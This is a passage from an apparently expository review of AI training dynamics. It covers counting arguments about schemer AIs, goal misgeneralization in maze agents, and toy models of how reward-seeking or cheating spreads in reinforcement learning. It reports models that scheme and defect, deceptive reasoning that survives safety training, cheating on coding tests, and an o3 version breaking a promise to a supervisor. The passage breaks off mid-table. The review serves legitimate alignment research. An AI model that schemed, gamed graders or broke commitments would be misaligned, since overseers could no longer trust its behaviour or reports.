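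| Number of rivals | Bits for each | Total weight of the rivals | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 40 | 2^−20 | 32 to 1 for the farmer's wishes |
| 2^25 (about 34 million) | 40 | 2^−15 | Even |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 40 | 2^−10 | 32 to 1 for the rivals |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 60 | 2^−30 | 32,768 to 1 for the farmer's wishes |

The rivals together outweigh the simpler goal if there are more than 2^k of them, where k is the number of extra bits each one needs. If each needs 40 extra bits, there are 2^40 possible strings of those bits, and a billion rivals use only about 1 in 1,000 of them. Their total weight, relative to that of the simpler goal, always equals this share. The argument that schemers are numerous therefore works only if they take up a large enough share of all possible descriptions, which a long list of examples can't establish.

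The result also depends on the strength of the simplicity bias. If a goal's weight were 2^(−0.75 × its length), the odds would favor the million rivals in the first row by 2.4 to 1. If all goals had equal weight, as in the strict counting argument, the odds would be a million to 1.

In the last row, each rival needs 20 extra bits, which could represent the reasoning that connects paper clips to apples. Whether to count this reasoning as part of the rivals' complexity is one of the main points in dispute. Carlsmith describes an analysis in which Hubinger assumes that schemers and non-schemers have the same world model and planning ability, so that only their goals differ in complexity. Carlsmith doubts this, because a schemer also has to work out why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating, which may take additional parameters. Byrnes responds that a powerful system would have learned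 to plan and deceive anyway, so it would already have most of those parameters. He concedes that deception may also take more computation each time the system acts.

There is also an argument that training favours schemers because it can choose the simplest of their many goals. Carlsmith's comparison of pleasure and wabi-sabi suggested that choosing a simpler goal may simplify the model very little once it has the relevant concepts. In another parody, Belrose and Pope argue that a simplicity bias should favour overfitting, because an overfitting network could follow a very simple rule outside its training data, giving the same answer to every input. This parody is weaker than their first because, as Carlsmith points out, fitting the training data and then switching to a constant answer doesn't seem simple overall.

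### Whether a network contains a goal to count

All these calculations treat a goal as something that can vary while the rest of the system stays the same. Carlsmith discusses accounts in which a model has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves whatever the slot contains. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are basic in this way. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that a goal is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour.

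The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes allowing equal probabilities only for whatever explains everything else. On this view, if goals explain behaviour, one might spread probability evenly over goals without having to do so over functions, and the comparison with overfitting would fail. If behaviour comes first, the counting argument can't be defended this way.

Belrose and Pope argue against separate goals on the grounds that a general-purpose planner with a replaceable goal is inefficient, because it has to retain information useful only for other goals, while a specialised network can take shortcuts. Even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it in any broad sense. They imagine a hospital program in which a language model proposes surgical plans and a second network, trained on past cases, picks the one it predicts is least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals,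 the program would probably find plans that exploit the second network's errors, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. It would be unlikely to choose blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery, because nothing in the past cases would lead the second network to score that plan especially well.

The example shows that an internal score need not work like a human ambition, but it doesn't rule out a network having ambitions. Carlsmith replies that people who buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York represent that goal and how the ticket serves it, and that AI systems that plan in the same way would have goals in a fairly strong sense. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems could only loosely be described as having goals. Belrose and Pope didn't mean to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having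 goals.

Belrose and Pope's other argument responds to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since catching either has fed frogs equally well. They reply that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at. Evolution, like gradient descent, only has to produce the right behaviour in likely situations. But those situations can change. One commenter pointed to South Korea, where the fertility rate has fallen to 0.78, although human drives evolved because they led people to have children. Similarly, it is uncertain how the robot will respond to a red ball, whether or not it has a goal slot. Goal reductionism therefore weakens the case for counting goals, but doesn't settle how trained behaviour will extend to new situations.

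### Arguments that depend less on counting

Carlsmith also describes two ways training could gradually lead to scheming. In the first, a model acquires an ambitious long-term goal because pursuing it happens to earn reward, and later understands training well enough to realise that performing well will protect that goal. In the second, the model already understands training, but its goal earns less than the maximum reward. Gradient descent then shifts the goal towards whichever high-reward goal is easiest to reach, which could be a schemer's.

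The number of suitable goals still matters somewhat, since a common kind of goal is more likely to be close to the model's starting point. But the result depends on where the model starts and on whether each small change increases reward. A half-formed plan to scheme might earn no extra reward, in which case gradient descent would not push the model to develop it. A goal that doesn't involve scheming might also be closer to the starting point.

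### What evidence would bear on the dispute

The weighted argument shows that schemers are likely only if their total prior weight exceeds that of the other high-reward models, after allowing for any extra reasoning that scheming requires. A critic only has to show that nobody knows these weights to conclude that the argument provides no evidence. Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify so low a figure unless scheming is very improbable without that argument, or there is separate evidence that training disfavours it.

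They offer some evidence of this second kind. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. But a schemer pursues the same goal before and after that change, so a bias towards smooth behaviour need not be a bias against the schemer's goal. Carlsmith also doubts that we can infer much from the absence of overfitting alone. If Bob plays golf in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not where he eats. We would need to identify a property that training favours and then show that schemers lack it.

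Comparing the goals of many trained copies might reveal such a property. But schemers would deliberately pass ordinary behavioural tests, so researchers would also have to look inside the models. If they could replace one represented goal with another and the model then planned competently for the new one, that would support the idea of a goal slot.

Hubinger cites experiments in which he and his colleagues trained language models to reason deceptively and then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared from small models but persisted in large ones, which he takes as evidence that training doesn't naturally remove it. Turner objects that the researchers had put the deception into the models directly, and that deception a model works out for itself, as a means to some other goal, might respond differently to training.

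## Feature salience, training order and chance in small trained agents

Researchers can measure a value generalisation prior more directly in small agents than in large networks, where nobody can yet count how many settings of the weights would produce a schemer. They train the agents on rewards that fit two goals equally well, then test them in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Most of these experiments use mazes and simple video games, which take little enough compute that researchers can repeat them many times.

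### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in agents built from deep neural networks. Langosco, Koch and colleagues designed the CoinRun test that Armstrong and colleagues later repeated. In the original test, too, the agent usually ran past the coin when it was no longer at the end of the level.

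Another agent was a mouse in a maze, rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was then placed somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. In other training runs, the researchers moved the cheese around within a region near the corner. This made location an imperfect guide, but the agent kept relying on it until the region was quite large.

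A third agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this goal partly because keys turned up more often than rewards did.

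The CoinRun agent also showed that a learner's estimate of future reward can differ from the goal it pursues. The agent was trained with a policy (the actor) and a separate value function (the critic). The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value being at the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave high estimates there whether or not a coin was present, and its estimates peaked just before the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, moving away from the place the critic rated highest.

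### How much variety training needs

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a smaller share might not be enough. Suppose the best possible score on any level is 1, and the intended goal and its rival require different actions in 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the rival goal then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training usually stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce this agent. Whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the paper's theorem does not cover.

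They tested this in three kinds of maze, with 0.001% to 10% of training levels separating the two goals. When the cheese was usually in a corner, and in a keys-and-chests maze, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. When the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough to stop the agent from going to the dish instead of the cheese. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not enough in every environment.

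Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing training levels by regret, the shortfall from the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret only when the cheese is away from the corner, so this method shows it more of those levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. A version that estimated the best score from the agent's past results did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because the agent rarely scored well enough by chance to reveal what score was possible.

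This method needs levels that separate the goals, or a way to generate them, and correct rewards in those levels. It could make good use of a single red ball in the orchard, but it could not help if the training program had no way to produce one.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It seemed to have learned to value colour more than shape.

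Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the program used in this test shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They built a smaller maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours, which cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They then trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

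The first experiment used 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sequence of mazes. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most of the agents could still navigate competently.

The researchers' explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is red and green together. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

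| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Given a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that uses the green channel can't see the line, so it goes to the gem and appears to care about colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both and tends to choose the line, as if it cared about shape. An agent that uses the red channel does the opposite in each case.

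Further tests partly supported this explanation. When 100 agents trained against black backgrounds had to choose between a red line and a green one, about half preferred each. An agent's choice between those lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent, however, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well.

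Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared only in the red channel. They expected these agents to prefer a yellow line to a red gem, since the yellow line looks the same as the training object in that channel, but about half preferred the gem. They offer no explanation for this, although they suggest elsewhere that some of these agents may have treated green and blue lines as walls. If so, the green in a yellow line might have led them to avoid it.

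Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trained ten agents would probably have missed this preference. The random seed alone can therefore change what an agent pursues, which is relevant to whether minds with the same design and training would share values.

### Preferences after two stages of training

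Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier training affects later values. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes in search of an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other move. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of each agent then trained on a second object, chosen from the eight that were red or black. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

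The tests put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, each a separate test environment. Every agent faced every pair 100 times.

Training had never required the agents to choose consistently between these objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If one object scores 100 points more than another, the agent should choose it 64% of the time. When fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This figure excludes near-ties and includes 190 additional agents, most of which had trained with a second object in the maze that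 gave no reward. A utility function therefore described these agents well even in situations they had never encountered in training.

The scores also measured salience, which is how readily an agent attached value to a feature. Shape was usually more salient than colour. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

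Values learned in the first stage usually persisted. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, even though the second stage rewarded neither feature. Agents trained on more features also pursued more of the test objects.

Existing values could also block new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It already valued red things, so it needed little further change to pursue a red cross. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the final values a great deal if the objects shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the objects had nothing in common.

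### A model of how the values form

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change these numbers.

In a simple version of the model, each feature i has a fixed salience sᵢ and a hidden number wᵢ that training can change. The agent's value for the feature is sᵢwᵢ, and its value v for an object is the sum of the values of the object's features. With one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

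e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training adjusts the hidden numbers by gradient ascent to increase this probability. On its own, this would push v up forever. The model therefore adds a bonus for some randomness in the agent's choices, with a weight τ. Working out the slope shows that v stops rising when it reaches 1/τ, which we can call the target value T. Each hidden number moves in proportion to its feature's salience, so the result of training to completion is

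new wᵢ = old wᵢ + sᵢ × (T − old v) / (sum of the squared saliences)

where the sum covers the features of the object that earns the reward.

Suppose shapes have a salience of 2, colours have a salience of 1, and the target value is 5. An agent with all its hidden numbers at zero trains on a red cross. The squared saliences add up to 4 + 1 = 5, and the gap to the target is also 5, so the hidden number for the cross rises to 2 × 5/5 = 2 and the one for red rises to 1. The cross is then worth 2 × 2 = 4 and red 1 × 1 = 1. Shape has twice the salience of colour but gets four times the value, because salience affects both how far the hidden number moves and how much that number adds to the value. The robot whose camera signalled redness with a 10 and ripeness with a 1 valued red a hundred times as much for the same reason.

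This update is a projection. If we plot the hidden numbers for the cross and for red on two axes, the pairs that give a red cross a value of 5 form a straight line, 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Training moves the agent to the nearest point on that line, which is (2, 1) if the agent starts at zero. With three hidden numbers the line becomes a plane, and with ten it becomes the equivalent of a plane in ten dimensions. A second stage of training starts where the first ended and moves the agent to the nearest point on another plane.

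The same numbers show how persistence, blocking and order effects arise:

| Training | Cross | Ring | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue ring | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the objects share no feature, so the second stage doesn't change the earlier values and the order makes no difference. In the third, a red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. The gap to the target is only 4, so the ring gains a value of 3.2 instead of 4. In the last row, the cross is already worth so much that blue gains almost nothing. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned to expect food after a sound learns little about a light that later accompanies the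 sound. The Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts this effect, partly inspired Brown and Young.

The full model also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another, because the agents showed such confusions. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents.

### How well the model predicts

The most demanding tests fitted the model to simple kinds of training, then used it to predict the results of more complicated ones. The table gives the average mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour, where zero means a perfect prediction.

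| Model | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without a second object in training, tested with one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same model, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same model, but ignoring all except the last stage | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Treating every outcome as equally likely | 0.378 | 0.366 |

An agent's history clearly matters, since a model that uses only the last stage does much worse. The order of the stages matters less. When fitted to all the data, the version that ignores order has a mismatch of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full model. The difference may be small partly because order could have little effect in most pairs of stages. Of the 96 agents with two stages and no second object, only 40 trained on two objects that shared exactly one feature. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet fully capture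 the effects of order.

In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This suits objects made by combining colours and shapes, but it might fail for a goal such as giving the farmer what she wants. Brown and Young used one network architecture, one learning algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two stages of training. They also trained each agent with only one seed, so given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond could be partly luck. The averages over many agents are more reliable, because each feature appears in many different combinations.

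### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to follow colour, whereas Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape. The size of the objects may be part of the reason. In the larger of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the line took up at most about four pixels when it was visible, so the agent had little shape to learn from. Brown and Young drew each object in a square 16 pixels wide. But object size can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line when the shapes were clearly visible.

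The particular colours and shapes also matter. A yellow line matches a yellow gem in two colour channels but a red line in only one. Replacing the red line with a green one made many agents appear to prefer shape. Brown and Young's model gives each feature a strength, which corresponds to the squared salience in the example above. The strength is 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. If Brown and Young had used only red and blue diamonds, they might have concluded that colour matters more than shape.

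Brown and Young's red and blue have no channel in common, so the explanation based on channels seems to predict that colour would matter even more in their mazes, but the floor may have changed this. It must have been lighter than black, because black objects were visible against it. If the floor was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as a dark cross in the green channel, and an agent relying on that channel would detect the shape but not the colour. Nobody has tested this. The two groups also used different convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and nobody has tried each network in the other's maze.

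### Children, image networks and other architectures

Children have a shape bias when they learn words. In the standard test, an experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and gives it a made-up name, such as "dax". Asked which other object is a dax, the child tends to choose one with the same shape over one with the same colour, size or texture. The bias is stronger in older children and stronger still in adults. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* describes the bias as appearing when children begin to recognise that shape is a reliable guide to the names of objects.

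In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave a similar test to networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One network matched objects by shape instead of colour 68% of the time on pictures from the psychologists' experiments and 97% on photographs from the web. The strength of this shape bias varied between 15 networks that differed only in their random seed, although all 15 classified photographs almost equally well.

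This resemblance to children is weaker than it looks. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) points out that the early results may have depended on comparing shape only with colour. People shown images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, classified them almost entirely by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet classified them by texture 57% to 83% of the time, depending on architecture, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023).

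Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, gave the children's test to agents trained on reward. An agent in a simulated room received a one-word instruction and earned points for bumping into the right object. It might learn that "dax" meant a black pencil, for example, and then have to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. What it chose depended on the other words it had learned:

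| Other words in training | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| 8 colours | Strongly towards colour |
| 8 colours and 8 shapes | Towards colour |
| 20 shapes | Towards shape |

The architecture was the same each time, so the difference came from the training. With equal numbers of colour and shape words, the agent still favoured colour, perhaps because its input contains colour directly, while it has to work out shape. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) explains that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel. Hill and colleagues suggest that Ritter and colleagues' networks favoured shape because ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour. Children also hear more words for shapes than for colours, so their shape bias may come partly from experience.

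In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with different architectures on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct label equally well, then tested them on figures in which these cues disagreed. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images, all relied mainly on colour. Their order of preference among the cues varied little across ten random seeds.

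The preferences matched a rough measure of complexity. For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn the labels from that cue alone. It had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. They also took networks that already relied on shape, size or orientation, randomly disturbed their weights and trained them again. The larger the disturbance, the more the retrained networks relied on colour. This fits the theory that simpler solutions take up more of the weight space.

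Other parts of a network's design can change such preferences, as the activation function did in Teney and colleagues' experiment with digits and coloured bands. But these networks were all trained on correct labels, and classifiers have to tell several colours or shapes apart, while Brown and Young's agents only had to find one object in a maze. None of the maze studies ran a comparable test for goals, which would mean training agents with different architectures on the same rewards in the same mazes, using many seeds for each.

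## When training favours wanting the reward itself

The agents in the maze experiments could come to want crosses or red things, but they saw no evidence of the program that scored them. A language model has read about reinforcement learning and often works on tasks with visible tests, so it can reason about how a grader will score its work. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that such reasoning guides its actions. Earning a high reward does not make a model reward-seeking, since the orchard robot can earn one without any concept of reward.

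Wanting reward is always reward-compatible, provided the learner can work out what earns reward. Other goals can fit the reward equally well, so the learner's inductive biases determine whether training produces this one.

### Two views of what reward strengthens

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whichever computations led to it, and that the learner need not come to want reward itself. Suppose the button that raises the robot's count was in the orchard throughout training. If the robot never presses it, reward never strengthens a tendency to press it. Meanwhile, a robot that likes ripe fruit keeps earning points for apples, and those points strengthen its liking for fruit.

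The opposing view accepts this mechanism but expects a different result in capable learners. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. A liking for ripe fruit earns nothing in a coding task, whereas working out what the grader wants can help in both fruit and coding tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal and that pursuing it takes no unnecessary reasoning, unlike collecting gold coins as a means of getting hydrogen. But the essay notes that these assumptions also make several motivations other than reward-seeking plausible.

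On either view, training can strengthen reward-seeking only if the learner sometimes does it. The outcome then depends on how often reward-seeking occurs at the start, how much more reward it earns than other ways of thinking, and how quickly those alternatives come to earn as much.

### A race between two skills

The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* puts these quantities into a toy model. An environment here is a type of task with its own way of scoring. In a given environment, the model reasons about reward in a share p of its attempts. Those attempts earn S on average, which the essay calls the reward-seeking skill. The other attempts earn L, the local skill, which consists of habits that work in this environment but may not help in others. The average reward is

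pS + (1 − p)L

The difference S − L is the skill gap. Under gradient ascent, the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p / (1 − p)), change at the rate

p(1 − p)(S − L)

They rise as long as the gap is positive, but very slowly if p is small, because the model has few such attempts to learn from. The two skills also improve, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. Each skill also has its own learning speed, or "learnability".

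So when p is small, reward-seeking may earn more reward at first, but nearly all the practice goes to the local skill, which can catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. According to the essay, reward-seeking can win in a single environment in two ways. Either it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or it starts with no advantage but improves so fast that it soon gains one.

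Training in more environments can change the result, because some skills transfer better than others. A model that learns to think about the grader in one environment may do so more often in others, while a trick for sorting lists may be useless elsewhere. Suppose reward-seeking initially earns 0.3 more than the local skill, and this gap shrinks linearly to zero over 1,000 training steps as the local skill improves. Summed over those steps, the gap is 0.3 × 1,000 / 2 = 150. While p is small, the equation implies that 1/p falls by the size of the gap at each step, so training in one environment lowers 1/p by 150 in total. If reward-seeking transfers fully and local skills don't transfer at all, training in N environments in parallel lowers 1/p by 150N.

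| Environments | Fall in 1/p | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | Ends at 1 in 850 | Ends at 1 in 9,850 |
| 5 | 750 | Ends at 1 in 250 | Ends at 1 in 9,250 |
| 10 | 1,500 | Takes over | Ends at 1 in 8,500 |
| 60 | 9,000 | Takes over | Ends at 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 15,000 | Takes over | Takes over |

The first starting point needs 7 environments and the second needs 67. A starting probability ten times smaller requires about ten times as many environments, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. *Physics of RL* reports roughly such a line. It also reports simulations in which the environments differed from one another, with more transfer between similar ones. The same pattern appeared for all three ways of arranging the environments.

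Variety helps in this example only because reward-seeking transfers better than the local skills. If the local skills also transferred fully, 100 environments would close the gap 100 times faster, and the total would still be 150.

### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, adds up transfers from different environments, and assumes that both skills could eventually become perfect. It also assumes that practising a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve attempts that do involve such thinking. It describes this last assumption as probably unrealistic, since a robot that is good at picking apples would presumably stay good at it while thinking about the counter. Dropping the assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

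One reader of the essay objected that the model should include the resources that reasoning uses. If reward-seeking in each environment depends on the local skill anyway, the extra reasoning may not help enough to justify those resources, and training should improve the local skill instead. But a single general skill might use fewer resources than thousands of local ones. Another reader objected that motives specific to a context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn.

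A third objection is that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. In the toy model, training favours anything that works across environments, which would include a desire to do what the user wants. That desire earns as much reward as reward-seeking does when graders are accurate, but reward-seeking earns more when graders give points for something else, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The toy model therefore gives a reason to expect varied training to produce general motives, but which motive it produces depends partly on how accurate the graders are.

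### Measuring how traits spread

Researchers have begun to replace the toy model's assumptions with measurements. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how a language model's traits change during reinforcement learning. The equation relates the change in a trait's average to its covariance with success, meaning how strongly the two vary together.

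Suppose a model mentions its grader in 10 of 100 attempts. Those 10 earn an average reward of 0.9 and the rest average 0.6, so the average across all 100 is 0.63. If training makes each attempt more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that mentions the grader rises from 10% to 10 × 0.9 / 63 = 14.3%. The Price equation gives the same answer. The covariance between mentioning the grader and reward, which is p(1 − p)(S − L) in the toy model, is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027. Dividing it by 0.63 gives an increase of 4.3 percentage points. The covariance is zero if no attempt mentions the grader.

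The trait spreads if it tends to occur in successful attempts, even if it doesn't cause the extra reward. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their estimates closely tracked the traits they measured in language models. Talk about graders could therefore become more common in training without helping to earn reward, so its spread alone is weak evidence that a model wants reward.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training procedures. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even if total computation stays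 the same.

In the table above, each added environment also added training, but the same numbers show why variety alone could matter. If a developer spends 100,000 steps on one environment, the local skill closes the gap in the first 1,000, so the gap still adds up to only 150. If the developer spreads those steps over 100 environments, each local skill gets just 1,000 steps, and the gap adds up to 150 in each environment, or 15,000 in total.

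### How training can amplify a small difference

Two motives that earn exactly the same reward can also end up with very different shares. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, shows this with toy models in which a learner has a score for each option and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^score. Policy gradient training changes each score at the rate

(probability of the option) × (its reward − the average reward)

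Options with equal rewards have the same second factor, but the more probable option has a larger first factor, so its score rises faster and it becomes even more probable.

Suppose a model fails at a task 90% of the time. It succeeds 6% of the time because it wants to help the user and 4% of the time because it wants to satisfy the grader. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Working through the equation gives:

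| Attempts that succeed | To help the user | To satisfy the grader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 2 |
| 74% | 55.5% | 18.5% | 3 |
| 92.5% | 77% | 15% | 5 |
| 98% | 88% | 10% | 9 |
| 99.5% | 94% | 5.5% | 17 |

If the starting shares were reversed, the grader would get 94%. The rewards would be the same in both cases, but the two models could act very differently wherever users and graders want different things. In the earlier example of minds A and B, evidence that fitted both hypotheses equally well left their odds unchanged. Here the odds grow from 1.5 to 17, even though both motives always earn the same reward.

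Chance can have the same effect, because an option that comes up more often in the first few samples of attempts gains an early advantage. When Geodesic started its simulations with two equally good options at equal probabilities, some runs ended near one option and some near the other. The results varied more with small samples and large steps.

A behaviour that starts out more common can spread faster for a while, even if it earns less reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work on a task earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. Suppose the model works honestly 9% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and otherwise fails, so its average reward is 0.082. The score for honest work rises at the rate 0.09 × 0.718 = 0.065, and the score for cheating at 0.01 × 0.918 = 0.009, so honest work spreads first. Once the model works honestly 98% of the time and cheats 2% of the time, its average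 reward is 0.804, which is more than honest work earns. The score for honest work then falls and the score for cheating rises, so cheating takes over with enough training.

Geodesic cautions that these are toy models and that the exact dynamics depend on how the scores determine the probabilities. In the standard replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population, two types that do equally well stay in the same ratio forever. Real motives may also earn slightly different rewards. Geodesic suggests that a motive to scheme might explain good behaviour slightly less well than a sincere one, because schemers sometimes defect. If so, training could favour the sincere motive even if it started out much rarer.

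### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that wants to satisfy its grader behaves like one that wants to satisfy its developers whenever the grader and developers agree. To distinguish the two motives, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed the grader and the developers each wanted. They trained the models on invented articles, memos and other documents that presented these wishes as facts, because models often recognise a prompt describing the grader's wishes as a test.

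The first experiments used coding style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned from the documents that graders reward single quotes while users prefer double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. Comparing which quotes the two copies use shows whether the model follows graders or users. Teaching a model only about the graders' preference would not have worked, because a model trying to please users might infer that users share that preference.

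To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original model already favoured graders. In a separate test, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

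Højmark and colleagues then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairings (of graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) and two directions of disagreement. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader in all three pairings that included it. Results for the other three pairings changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from documents. The trend towards the grader was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and mixed on the other two.

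Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could only finish its task by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed that graders reward finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Broke its promise when it believed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
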